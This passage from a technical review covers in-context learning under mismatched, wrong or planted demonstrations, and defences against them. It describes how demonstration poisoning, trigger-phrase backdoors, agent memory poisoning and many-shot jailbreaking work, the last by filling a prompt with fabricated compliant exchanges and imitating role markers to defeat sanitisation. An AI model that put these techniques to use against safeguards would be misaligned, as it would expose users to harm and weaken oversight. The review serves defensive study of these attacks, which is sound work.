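A bare answer such as "riding" gives a model little to learn from, so Huang and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning to the demonstrations. They tested models with 3 to 72 billion weights, along with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They paired each open model with a reasoning version, which was trained further to write out steps before answering. The reasoning version first wrote the steps for each demonstration itself, so that the demonstrations had the same form as its expected answers.

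The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the best result with one, two, four or eight such demonstrations and the result with none. The demonstrations come from the same dataset as the query. ScienceQA consists of science questions, while A-OKVQA and M³CoT require several steps of reasoning about a picture.

| Reasoning model | A-OKVQA | ScienceQA | M³CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-R1 (3B) | −2.6 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
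| InternVL2.5-4B-MPO | −1.3 | −0.4 | −6.0 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 0.0 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | −1.2 | −0.3 | −4.5 |
| LLaVA-CoT (11B) | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| VL-Rethinker-72B | +0.5 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.6 | +1.0 | +3.3 |

Only 8 of the 21 changes are positive, although picking the best of four results favours the demonstrations. Model size makes no obvious difference.

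The format of the demonstrations also affected LLaVA-CoT's score on M³CoT. The model scored 56.3% without demonstrations and 42.3% with eight demonstrations that contained only answers. Adding reasoning to the demonstrations raised the score to 51.0%. Most of the drop therefore came from omitting the reasoning steps the model had learned to write, but even with those steps included, the score was 5.3 points lower than without demonstrations.

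Better reasoning in the demonstrations usually made little difference. Huang and colleagues removed demonstrations for which the model had reached a wrong answer, supplied reasoning from the dataset, or did both. VL-Rethinker-7B's accuracy never changed by more than 1.5 points. They take this as evidence that models are insensitive to the quality of demonstrations. But InternVL2.5-4B-MPO gained between 3.0 and 7.3 points on M³CoT when they removed the demonstrations with wrong answers, so those demonstrations had been affecting its answers. It still scored lower than it did with no demonstrations.

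Retrieving similar demonstrations helped the ordinary version of Llama-3.2 on several datasets, but LLaVA-CoT, the reasoning model built on it, did better with random ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that similar questions often share an answer but not a line of reasoning. Copying answers from similar questions can therefore help a model, but imitating their reasoning may lead it to follow steps that don't apply.

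### Three kinds of shift

Replacing TextVQA with OK-VQA changes the pictures, the questions and the typical answers at once. *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of shift separately. Let x be an input, y its answer, and P the distribution that the demonstrations or test items come from.

- In a domain shift, the demonstrations and the queries come from different parts of a dataset, such as different hospitals or styles of picture. For example, the demonstrations are photographs of animals and the query is a drawing.
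- In a label shift, P(y) differs but P(x | y) does not. For example, seven of the eight demonstrations show two-legged animals, while half of the queries show four-legged ones. Animals with a given number of legs look the same in both.
- In a spurious-correlation shift, some feature s has nothing to do with the answer but predicts it in the demonstrations, and P(y | s) is different for the queries. For example, every bird in the demonstrations stands on grass and every dog on sand, while in the queries the birds are on sand and the dogs on grass.

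They tested GPT-4 and Gemini with up to eight demonstrations. Domain shift did little damage. On data that included skin lesions, CT scans and wildlife photographs, demonstrations from another domain clearly improved accuracy and were only slightly less useful than matching ones. (The study's abstract lists domain shift among the models' weaknesses, but its experiments do not support this.)

Label shift was more harmful. The experiment used eight demonstrations from two classes and kept the test items the same. The table gives accuracy with four demonstrations of each class, and the range of changes in accuracy when the split was 1:7, 2:6, 6:2 or 7:1. XCOVFour and NIH-Chest contain chest X-rays, and CT-XCOV contains CT scans.

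| Model and dataset | Accuracy with a 4:4 split | Change with unequal splits, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XCOVFour | 91.7% | −9.7 to +4.1 |
| GPT-4, NIH-Chest | 75.7% | −9.4 to −3.8 |
| GPT-4, CT-XCOV | 54.0% | −9.5 to −3.8 |
| Gemini, XCOVFour | 82.8% | −12.9 to −8.3 |
| Gemini, NIH-Chest | 68.0% | −7.7 to −0.4 |
| Gemini, CT-XCOV | 79.0% | −13.1 to −4.8 |

Accuracy fell in 22 of the 24 unequal conditions, and the average drop across all 24 was about six points. The losses did not grow steadily with the imbalance, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

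A model that reasons well can still show a fall of this kind. Suppose a picture alone favours class B by 2 to 1. A learner that has seen seven cases of class A and one of class B might reasonably expect about 80% of future cases to be A, which is odds of 4 to 1. Combined with the picture, this gives odds of 2 to 1 for A, and the answer changes from B to A. This inference would be correct if the demonstrations were a fair sample of the queries, so a specification has to state whether the model should treat them as a fair sample.

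To test the effect of spurious correlations, Zhang and colleagues drew demonstrations of one class from one domain and demonstrations of the other class from a second domain, then reversed the pairing in the test items. GPT-4's accuracy on coloured handwritten digits fell from 89.6% without demonstrations to 49.0% with two, then rose to 78.4% with four and 80.3% with eight. Gemini's accuracy on wildlife photographs fell from 92.9% to 78.6% with two demonstrations, then rose to 93.6% with eight.

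The recovery is hard to explain as the model learning which feature matters, because every demonstration fits both "answer by class" and "answer by domain". Eight demonstrations therefore distinguish these rules no better than two. The extra examples may have clarified the task in some other way, so that the model's training determined which rule it followed.

In seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was higher with eight demonstrations containing the misleading correlation than with none. That comparison understates the harm, because demonstrations without the correlation might have helped much more. On skin lesions, for instance, Gemini gained 5.9 points from eight demonstrations with the correlation and 22.3 points from eight matching demonstrations in a separate experiment. The two experiments used different test items, so the difference is only a rough guide.

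### Retrieval when the image encoder is out of its depth

An earlier study of medical images found domain shift to be a more serious problem. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, gave Gemini a single demonstration from a different source, such as another hospital, chosen at random or by similarity to the query. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

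| Dataset | No demonstration | Random | Most similar | Most similar, retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue) | 54.2 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 62.8 |
| COVID (types of pneumonia) | 52.8 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 54.2 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 32.6 | 25.7 | 28.7 | 40.9 |
| NIH-Chest (lung disease) | 13.3 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 13.4 |

Choosing the most similar demonstration beat random choice on all four datasets, but on three of them it was still worse than no demonstration.

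The retriever uses CLIP, an image encoder trained on general pictures and captions, to turn each picture into a list of numbers. It then picks the picture whose list is closest in direction to the query's. This works if the encoder places pictures with the same diagnosis close together, but on these medical datasets CLIP classified images barely better than chance. The chosen picture may share the query's colouring or come from the same make of scanner, yet have a different diagnosis. When the encoder cannot handle a mismatch, the retriever therefore chooses worse demonstrations for the main model.

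Zhou and colleagues retrained the encoder on labelled images so that pictures of the same class from different hospitals ended up close together (last column of the table). With up to seven demonstrations, the gain over no demonstrations reached 34.2 points on Camelyon17 and 16.9 points on HAM10000. *From Small to Large* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025), a journal version, repeats these figures.

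Most of this gain was possible without demonstrations in the prompt. A separately retrained image encoder, used directly as a classifier, gained 32.4 points on Camelyon17 and 12.3 on HAM10000. As with the label vote in the study by Baldassini and colleagues, a good retriever may account for nearly all of the gain, with the model doing little more than repeating the retrieved label.

The averages also hide large effects in opposite directions. The retrained retriever raised accuracy from 44.2% to 67.1% on one half of the COVID dataset and lowered it from 62.2% to 39.9% on the other.

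Zhou and colleagues also tried 50 demonstrations on each of 77 queries from one hospital. For 73 of the queries (95%), at least one demonstration led to a correct answer, which they present as a potential gain of 40 points. But the task has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random 50 times per query would almost certainly get every query right at least once. The result shows that answers vary with the demonstration, but it doesn't show that choosing better demonstrations could raise accuracy to 95%.

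Both groups used Gemini and skin-lesion images, yet they disagree about whether demonstrations from another domain help. The number of demonstrations may explain some of the disagreement. HAM10000 has seven classes, so a single random demonstration usually shows only a label that is wrong for the test image, which in effect adds an extreme label shift to the domain shift. Zhang and colleagues used at least two demonstrations and balanced test sets. The choice of model also matters, since even a random demonstration helped GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus on the same images in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

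### Copying or learning

Huang and colleagues conclude that current vision-language models rely on shallow cues instead of learning from demonstrations as intended. They mention copying the answer of a similar demonstration and majority voting (giving the answer that occurs most often in the prompt).

Their experiments do not justify so broad a conclusion, because the tasks are well defined without demonstrations. If a model can already answer the questions, its accuracy will stay flat whether or not it can learn from demonstrations. InternVL2.5-8B-MPO, for instance, had trained on ScienceQA and scored 98.6% on it without demonstrations. When the demonstrations are mismatched, flat accuracy may even be the desired result. The leg-counting specification in the first section requires that correct demonstrations leave the count unchanged.

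Results differ on tasks that do depend on demonstrations. Models infer some hidden rules from pictures, and demonstrations help larger models with images that conflict with a training prior. The label-shift experiment is also evidence against copying as a general explanation. With four demonstrations of each class, copying one of the eight answers at random would be right half the time and a majority vote would tie, but GPT-4 scored 91.7% on XCOVFour.

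Copying and voting are still real failure modes. Qwen lost 5.6 points with retrieved TextVQA examples, which would not have happened if it had ignored its demonstrations. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning*, describe a clear case from bird identification. The query shows a Magnolia Warbler, but the demonstrations are its nearest neighbours, which are mostly Myrtle Warblers, and the model answers "Myrtle Warbler". Every demonstration is correct and comes from the same dataset as the query.

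An auditor can measure voting by selecting queries for which the most common demonstrated answer is wrong and recording how often the model gives that answer. Measuring copying requires a baseline, because a wrong answer may match a demonstrated one by coincidence. Suppose 30% of a model's wrong answers match an answer demonstrated in the prompt. If 25% of the wrong answers it gives without demonstrations also match one of those demonstrated answers, copying accounts for only about five of the 30 percentage points.

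### Newer models and remaining gaps

Research published in 2026 covers newer models, but mostly with demonstrations that match the query. Xiong and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL with 32 demonstrations from the query's own dataset. On bird species, Gemma 3-12B scored 30.3% without demonstrations, 29.3% with random ones and 76.4% with the most similar ones. Choosing the most similar demonstrations could also lower scores, even within the same dataset. On VizWiz, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 75.8% without demonstrations, 74.5% with random ones and 70.8% with the most similar ones.

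Xiong and colleagues then replaced half of the similar pictures with ones that differ from the query in an important attribute, such as the markings on a bird's head. This raised Gemma 3-4B's accuracy on birds from 65.4% to 72.0%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 82.2%. Gemma's gain grew when they deleted most of the pool of pictures, which left fewer close matches to retrieve.

Wang and colleagues deliberately avoided mismatched demonstrations. They argue that examples from a general pool of picture questions are often so loosely related to the query that a model can learn only the format from them. Their results with matching demonstrations therefore show what current models can do under good conditions, but do not repeat the test by Huang and colleagues. Newer models might also respond less to demonstrations of any kind. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos,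 Colombini and Avila (2025) compared seven models on image captioning and found that training on instructions can reduce reliance on demonstrations.

None of these studies varies the share of mismatched demonstrations, so they cannot show whether four unsuitable examples among sixteen do a quarter of the damage that sixteen would do, or nearly all of it. The swap between TextVQA and OK-VQA does not separate the effect of unfamiliar pictures from that of unfamiliar questions or answer styles. The label-shift results cover two classes at a time, and the spurious-correlation results lack a control with the same number of demonstrations and no correlation. In practice, these shifts also occur together. For example, a new hospital may have different scanners, a different mix of diseases and its own labelling habits. The loss from the combined shifts need not equal the sum of the losses from each.

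## Experiments with wrong or planted demonstrations

The demonstrations in the shift experiments were correct, even when they did not suit the query. Real collections of demonstrations also contain wrong answers, some caused by careless labelling and others planted by people who want the model to fail. Demonstrations can also teach a model harmful behaviour, but the harm in the following experiments is that the model answers incorrectly.

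### One wrong demonstration among four

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) measured the effect of a single error in the demonstrations, using two text tasks that models cannot solve without them. In one, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, as in the operator task from VL-ICL Bench. In the other, invented words stand for colours and objects, so that "zandolex" might mean purple. They tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Without demonstrations, the models scored 32% to 42% on operators, not far above guessing, and at most 8% on invented words. With four correct demonstrations, they scored 82% to 99%.

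The researchers then gave one demonstration an answer that followed a different rule. If three examples showed addition, the fourth might be "7 ? 2" with the answer 5. They did this at each position in turn, with four, six and eight demonstrations, and compared every altered prompt with an otherwise identical clean one. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average, and by up to 58 on operators. It fell even when seven of eight demonstrations were correct.

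A learner that allowed for errors would still have strongly favoured the correct rule after one wrong demonstration. In the earlier leg-counting calculation, each informative demonstration favoured one rule by 9 to 1. At that ratio, and with no initial preference between the rules, three correct demonstrations and one wrong one give odds of 81 to 1 for the correct rule, and seven correct and one wrong give odds of more than 500,000 to 1.

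When the wrong demonstration turned a correct operator answer into an incorrect one, the new answer matched the planted operator in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. A model that picked at random between the two wrong operators would match the planted one about half the time.

The same change also did more damage at some positions in the prompt than at others, although every demonstration carried equal evidence about the rule. An auditor who corrupts only the last demonstration therefore learns little about the effect of corrupting the first.

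Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each operator in a model's internal state. With one wrong demonstration in the prompt, the classifiers could detect both the correct and the planted operator from the early and middle layers. A clear preference for an answer appeared only in the late layers. In one late layer, the wrong demonstration lowered the probability of the correct operator from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the planted one from 0 to 0.22.

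They linked the failure to two groups of attention heads, the components that let a model use information from other parts of its prompt. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend heavily to particular positions, and their output changes sharply when a wrong answer appears there. "Susceptible heads", mostly in the late layers, support the correct rule less when the prompt contains an error.

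Jiao and colleagues switched off five to ten of these heads to reduce the errors. On corrupted operator prompts, this improved accuracy by up to 11.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 10.3% for Qwen3-0.6B, but by no more than 1.9% for Qwen3-4B. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain would take a model from 60% to 66% accuracy. Switching off random heads reduced accuracy, which suggests that the chosen heads contribute to the errors. They do not report how switching off the chosen heads affects accuracy on prompts without errors.

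### From accidents to attacks

A mislabelled example can get into a prompt in several ways, and each gives the person responsible a different amount of control.

| Source of the error | What an adversary controls | What an evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Nothing | Lost accuracy |
| A wrong answer in a chosen place | One answer and its position | Lost accuracy, and how often answers follow the planted rule |
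| A demonstration optimised against the model | The content of a demonstration | Lost accuracy, or how often the model gives a chosen output |
| An altered image | The picture in one demonstration | The same, with the query's picture left clean |
| A planted entry in a store | A record, but not the prompts that will contain it | How often prompts include the record, and its effect when they do |

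Lost accuracy measures untargeted error, where any wrong answer counts as damage. If the adversary wants a specific answer t, the evaluator needs a different measure:

forced-output effect = p(A = t | altered demonstrations) − p(A = t | clean demonstrations)

The second term matters because models give some answers often even without an attack. Suppose an adversary wants the answer "4", and the model gives it for 60% of animals after the attack. If the model gave that answer for 55% of them before the attack, the attack accounts for only five percentage points.

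*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on a two-class problem kept 100% accuracy when 20% of the labels in the prompt were randomly flipped, and still did well at 40%. Jiao and colleagues' language models lost far more from a smaller share of errors. The small transformers may have been more robust because they were trained on a single kind of problem.

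Errors chosen to do damage are worse than random ones. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained small transformers to choose repeatedly among five options with unknown average payoffs. The model's earlier choices and their payoffs served as the demonstrations in its prompt. An attacker could falsify 40% of the payoffs during a run of 500 choices. Regret is the total payoff lost by not always choosing the best option. An ordinarily trained model had a regret of 12.1 with unaltered payoffs, 37.3 with random shifts, and 61.6 when an attacker had learned, by attacking a similar model, which shifts did the most harm. Testing with random errors alone would have revealed only about half of the extra loss the attacker caused.

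The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that optimised changes to the text of demonstrations reduced the accuracy of large language models, including GPT-4, by up to 10%. In Jiao and colleagues' study, a plainly wrong answer sometimes caused larger losses, but their tasks depend entirely on the demonstrations. An optimised example may also have to blend in with the rest of the data, which is a requirement in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024). That paper adds that an attacker has less freedom with words than with numbers.

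The theorem that one altered demonstration can make linear attention produce any output assumes that the attacker knows the query. Attacks on language models do not always require this. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) found that altered demonstrations could also cause errors on queries they were not designed for, and that adding demonstrations could make a model less robust.

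An attacker can force a model's output using only correctly labeled demonstrations. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack in which the attacker controls the demonstrations for a task such as judging the sentiment of reviews. The demonstrations make the model give the attacker's chosen label whenever a query contains a certain harmless-looking phrase, and the attack is meant to leave other queries unaffected. Checking the labels or testing accuracy on ordinary queries would probably not reveal it.

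### Altered images in the demonstrations

Few published studies alter the pictures in demonstrations while leaving the query clean, and most of the changes they make are crude. *From Introspection to Best Practices* (2024) added random noise to the demonstrations' pictures, kept their questions and answers fixed, and found that performance barely changed. But when Baldassini and colleagues swapped the pictures for random ones, accuracy at naming objects collapsed. Both experiments measured untargeted error. Few studies appear to have tested whether an optimised change to a demonstration's picture, too small for people to notice, can make a model give a chosen answer to a clean query.

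Attacks on the query's own image are much more common, but they don't test how altered demonstrations affect the model. The model has to use the query image, because the question is about it. An altered demonstration image can affect the answer only indirectly, for example by changing the rule that the model infers, and the clean query image may provide evidence against that rule. The success rate of query attacks could therefore overstate the danger that an altered demonstration poses to any one answer, but understate the total damage, since thousands of queries may share that demonstration.

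Training against query attacks may also do little to protect a model against altered demonstrations. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) found that training a vision-language model on altered instructions protected it against rewording, but that it resisted altered images only when trained on altered images. Both changes were to the query, so the study did not measure protection against altered demonstrations.

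If altering the pictures in a model's demonstrations has no effect, the model may be robust to the change, or it may be ignoring the pictures. An evaluator should therefore first swap the pictures so that they contradict their labels. If accuracy falls, the model was using the pictures, and its resistance to subtler changes is evidence of robustness.

### Planted entries in a store

Many systems retrieve their demonstrations from a store of past examples. Someone who plants an entry there cannot choose which prompts will include it. Over N queries, the expected number of extra wrong answers is

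N · r · h

where r is the share of queries whose prompt includes the entry and h is the increase in the probability of a wrong answer when it does. If r is 0.5% and h is 0.4, the entry causes 20 extra errors in 10,000 queries. An evaluator who places the bad demonstration directly in the prompt measures h but learns nothing about r.

*MemForm* (2026) distinguishes four ways to corrupt the memory of an agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps. An adversary can write false content directly, falsify the experiences from which the agent forms its memory, influence which experiences it keeps, or change their order. In the last two cases, every stored record may be true.

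*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems on 155 long, multi-session tasks. All five were susceptible to planted content, though its effects varied substantially. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) do not cover attacks through memory. However, much of the planted material in such studies consists of instructions, which a model may obey without learning from them as examples.

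*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested the effect of wrong content more directly by giving Qwen3-Coder-Next written "skills" for 30 tasks in a simulated set of apps. The model completed 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with useful ones, and 20% with skills that stated an incorrect rule. The wrong skills did little measurable harm compared with having none, since three points is about one task out of 30, but the model did clearly worse with them than with useful skills, by 20 points.

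### Agents that reuse their own runs

An agent that stores its past runs and later retrieves them as demonstrations can end up with wrong demonstrations even without an adversary. When it retrieves a wrong run, it can produce another wrong run, which it also stores.

A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose an agent retrieves one past run at random for each task, and makes an error 20% of the time if that run was correct and 70% of the time if it was wrong. Let e be the error rate after the store has filled up with the agent's own runs. Then

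e = 0.2 + 0.5e

which gives e = 0.4. The error rate doubles and then levels off. If a filter keeps every correct run and removes 80% of the wrong ones, the rate settles at about 23%.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of filling the store in real agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, another planned short driving paths, and a third identified attacks on a computer network. Each agent began with 100 or 180 records. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

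| New runs added to the store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents did worse when they stored every run than when they stored no new runs, and the difference was clear for the first two agents. The health-records agent was 13% accurate, so nearly nine out of ten runs it added to its store were wrong.

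To isolate the effect of errors in the store, the researchers repeated the driving experiment with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with the true ones, which improved performance. When the agent stored everything, or everything the language model approved, the gap between the two versions grew over time, which is consistent with errors spreading. They also found that the agent's output resembled the stored output more closely when the retrieved task was more similar to the current one, so better retrieval makes the agent more likely to repeat a stored error.

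Correct runs are not always useful either. *REM* (2026) found that simply giving coding agents past runs did not raise their success rate, even when the researchers supplied the right run. The same memory helped mid-ability agents but made the strongest ones worse. A fall in accuracy after retrieval therefore does not prove that the store contains errors.

Some agents also store general rules that they derive from their runs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou point out that deleting a bad rule leaves behind the runs it influenced, from which the agent may derive the same rule again. They compared agents that kept such guidance with agents that wrote it for one task and then discarded it. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 26.7% of the time when it kept the guidance and 54.7% when it discarded it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 92.7% and 96.0%. These results favour discarding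 the guidance but do not show that recurring errors caused the difference. Rules associated with failure tended to descend from other such rules, but the researchers describe this as a correlation they have not fully verified.

### What defences cost

How well filtering works depends on how well the filter recognises errors. For the health-records agent, the language-model filter more than doubled accuracy compared with storing everything. But the store grew by about 1,780 runs while the agent solved only about 750 tasks correctly, so more than half of the added runs must have been wrong. The stricter filter did better with a store about half the size, but it needed the right answer to every task, which in practice a person would have to supply or check.

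A poor filter can also remove good examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues deleted records that had often led to bad results. The network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged the results against known answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them.

Another possible filter would remove demonstrations that are surprising given the model's training. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) suggests that wrong labels should be surprising because they contradict patterns from training. But a correctly labelled photograph of a three-legged peacock also contradicts those patterns, so in the leg-counting task the filter could remove the demonstrations that distinguish counting from recall.

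Aggregation limits the effect of one bad demonstration without identifying it. The user divides the demonstrations into separate groups, runs the query once with each group, and takes the most common answer. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes this approach for training data, where each voting model is trained on a different part of the dataset. Suppose 15 demonstrations form five groups and all five give the same answer. One altered demonstration can change at most one vote, so an adversary must alter demonstrations in at least three groups to change the result. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) similarly uses the winning answer's lead to guarantee how much tampering a prediction can withstand.

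This protection requires five model runs for each query, each with only three demonstrations. Jiao and colleagues' clean results give some idea of how much accuracy is lost with smaller groups. Across their four models and two tasks, accuracy with four demonstrations was at most four points lower than with eight, and sometimes higher. Tasks that need many demonstrations would lose more. The protection also weakens if an adversary can plant enough entries to reach several groups.

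Training can prepare a model for corrupted context. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained transformers and attackers together, so the transformers learned to choose well as the attackers learned to do more damage. A fixed attacker shifts each option's payoffs by a set amount, while an adaptive attacker responds to the transformer's earlier choices. The table shows regret when attackers could falsify 40% of payoffs (lower is better).

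| Training | Honest payoffs | Random shifts | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.1 | 37.3 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Against fixed attackers | 13.8 | 39.7 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Training against fixed attackers removed most of the damage they caused and made performance on uncorrupted payoffs slightly worse, but it gave little protection against adaptive attackers. Training against adaptive attackers protected against both kinds but led to higher regret on uncorrupted payoffs, though this regret varied widely between runs. Neither version handled random shifts better than the ordinary model, so the resistance to attackers did not extend to corruption in general.

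Training against attackers reduced performance under honest rewards more in a second task, where the model had to find a goal on a grid. The total reward fell from 306.8 to 267.4, or about 13%. Under an attack designed for the ordinary model, the same training raised the reward from 143.5 to 267.5. The models were small transformers, and training them required the correct action for every case. The method would be harder to apply to a general language model, because nobody can list the correct answer to every prompt it might receive.

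## How behaviour changes with the number of demonstrations

A prompt can contain one wrong demonstration among eight, or hundreds of demonstrations that all show the same unwanted behaviour. With hundreds, researchers can plot the probability of the behaviour against the number of demonstrations, much as they would plot patients' responses against the dose of a drug. If they know the shape of the curve, they can estimate how likely the behaviour is at numbers of demonstrations they did not test.

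### The many-shot result

During 2023, the longest prompts that public models accepted grew from the length of an essay to the length of several novels. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested how well safety training worked on these longer prompts. Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. They filled prompts with made-up exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. They presented the assistant's replies as the model's own earlier ones and ended each prompt with a new request.

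Five such demonstrations had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, all five models compared, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, adopted the demonstrated answers when given about 128 demonstrations.

Those models are now history, but the shape of the curve is still of interest. If n is the number of demonstrations and P the probability of a particular harmful response, the results followed a power law:

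−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

E is the average over many requests, and a lower value of the left side means a more probable response. When K is zero, the logarithm of the left side is log C − α·log n, so the results form a straight line on a log-log plot. The intercept, log C, describes how unlikely the behaviour is after one demonstration, and the slope, −α, describes how fast the model picks up the behaviour from more demonstrations. The left side cannot fall below K, so the typical probability cannot rise above e^(−K), however long the prompt is.

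Log-probabilities can show changes that a count of harmful answers would miss. A behaviour that becomes ten times as likely, rising from 0.01% to 0.1%, will usually still not appear in 100 sampled answers. However, an average of logarithms is not a success rate. If the probability of complying is 0.9 for one request and 0.001 for another, the formula uses their geometric mean, 0.03, although the model would comply 45% of the time. A model answering in free text can also comply in more than one way, so Anil and colleagues counted harmful answers as well.

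### Delaying an effect or limiting it

Suppose −log p = 4n^(−1/2). The first row of the table gives the resulting probabilities, and the other rows show how three kinds of safety training might change them.

| Curve | 1 shot | 16 shots | 64 shots | 256 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 4n^(−1/2) | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Constant doubled: 8n^(−1/2) | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Exponent halved: 4n^(−1/4) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
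| Floor added: 4n^(−1/2) + 3 | 0.0009 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Doubling the constant C gives by far the best result with one demonstration. But the second row only repeats the first with a delay, because reaching any given probability now takes four times as many demonstrations. In general, multiplying C by r multiplies the required number by r^(1/α), so the delay is longer when α is smaller. Halving the exponent has no effect with one demonstration, but its effect grows as demonstrations are added. An evaluator who tested only with 16 demonstrations could not tell these two kinds of training apart.

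Anil and colleagues found that safety training mostly had the effect shown in the second row. Ordinary supervised training and reinforcement learning raised the intercept and left the slope about the same. They then trained models on prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations followed by a harmless reply, and tested them with longer prompts. The intercept rose again, but the slope did not change. They acknowledge that a delay may be enough for a model that accepts only short prompts, but they also found that other manipulations of the prompt can lower the intercept again.

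The same kind of law also described results on six sets of ordinary text questions, on subjects such as logic, general knowledge and common sense. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a plain-language account of the research, therefore suggests that the attack is a special case of in-context learning. If the same mechanism produces both effects, a change that makes extra demonstrations less effective for the attack could also make them less useful for ordinary tasks. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to have steeper slopes, so the models that learn best from demonstrations could be the easiest to mislead with them.

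A similar curve is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, though, because very different processes can produce power laws. Anil and colleagues worked out two simple mechanisms that would produce a power law and left testing them to later work.

They had more success when they put a written warning before and after the prompt. On requests involving deception, with 205 harmful demonstrations, the warning lowered the rate of harmful answers from 61% to 2%. Placing examples of refusals at the start lowered it only to 54%. They left the effect of such warnings on ordinary use to future work.

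### Training that flattens the slope

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) contradicts the earlier finding that training does not change the slope. The study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts with an appropriate final reply. Others, meant to preserve in-context learning, were ordinary conversations or number sequences that the model had to continue.

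They also examined sanitisation, in which the company hosting a model removes the special markers of message roles from user input. An attacker then has to imitate the markers with ordinary text. Half of the harmful training prompts contained such imitations.

Two language models judged the answers to prompts with 48 demonstrations. On one set of harmful requests, they rated about 55% of the original model's answers appropriate, compared with 98% after fine-tuning. When the demonstrations insulted the user, fine-tuning raised the share of appropriate answers from 3–4% to 97–100%. Sanitisation without fine-tuning was enough on three of the four test sets, but it left more than half of the answers inappropriate on the insult set.

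With imitation markers, fine-tuning changed the slope for insults from −0.013 to +0.005 per doubling of the number of demonstrations and left the intercept unchanged. The positive slope means that additional insults made an insulting reply slightly less likely. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope flattened from −0.022 to −0.013 and the intercept rose.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study to their imitation markers. Without the markers, training affected only the kinds of prompt it included. Prompt length could also explain the difference. They trained on prompts with up to 49 or 65 demonstrations and tested with at most 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained with up to ten and tested with up to 30. A model may resist prompts as long as those it was trained on but not longer ones. The results cannot rule this out, because Llama's context window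 held only 8,192 tokens in these experiments.

The researchers estimated that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on the first set of requests at around 256 demonstrations, about four times what its context window could hold. Such forecasts are sensitive to small errors in the slope. For prompts with genuine markers, the estimated slope was −0.011 ± 0.002. With the published intercept of 0.10, a slope of −0.013 puts the threshold near 200 demonstrations, and −0.009 puts it near 2,200.

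Fine-tuning preserved ordinary in-context learning, at least on the task tested. The model had to turn a row of ones and zeros into a row of "odds" and "evens" from examples alone, and the original and fine-tuned versions did equally well with 1 to 64 examples. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can flatten the harmful slope without flattening the useful one, though it comes from one task and one small model. The fine-tuned model did somewhat worse in long, harmless conversations. When asked which of two replies was more appropriate, judges chose the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%. The fine-tuned model's replies were acceptable on their own but gave fewer explanations and lists.

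### One refusal after hundreds of harmful answers

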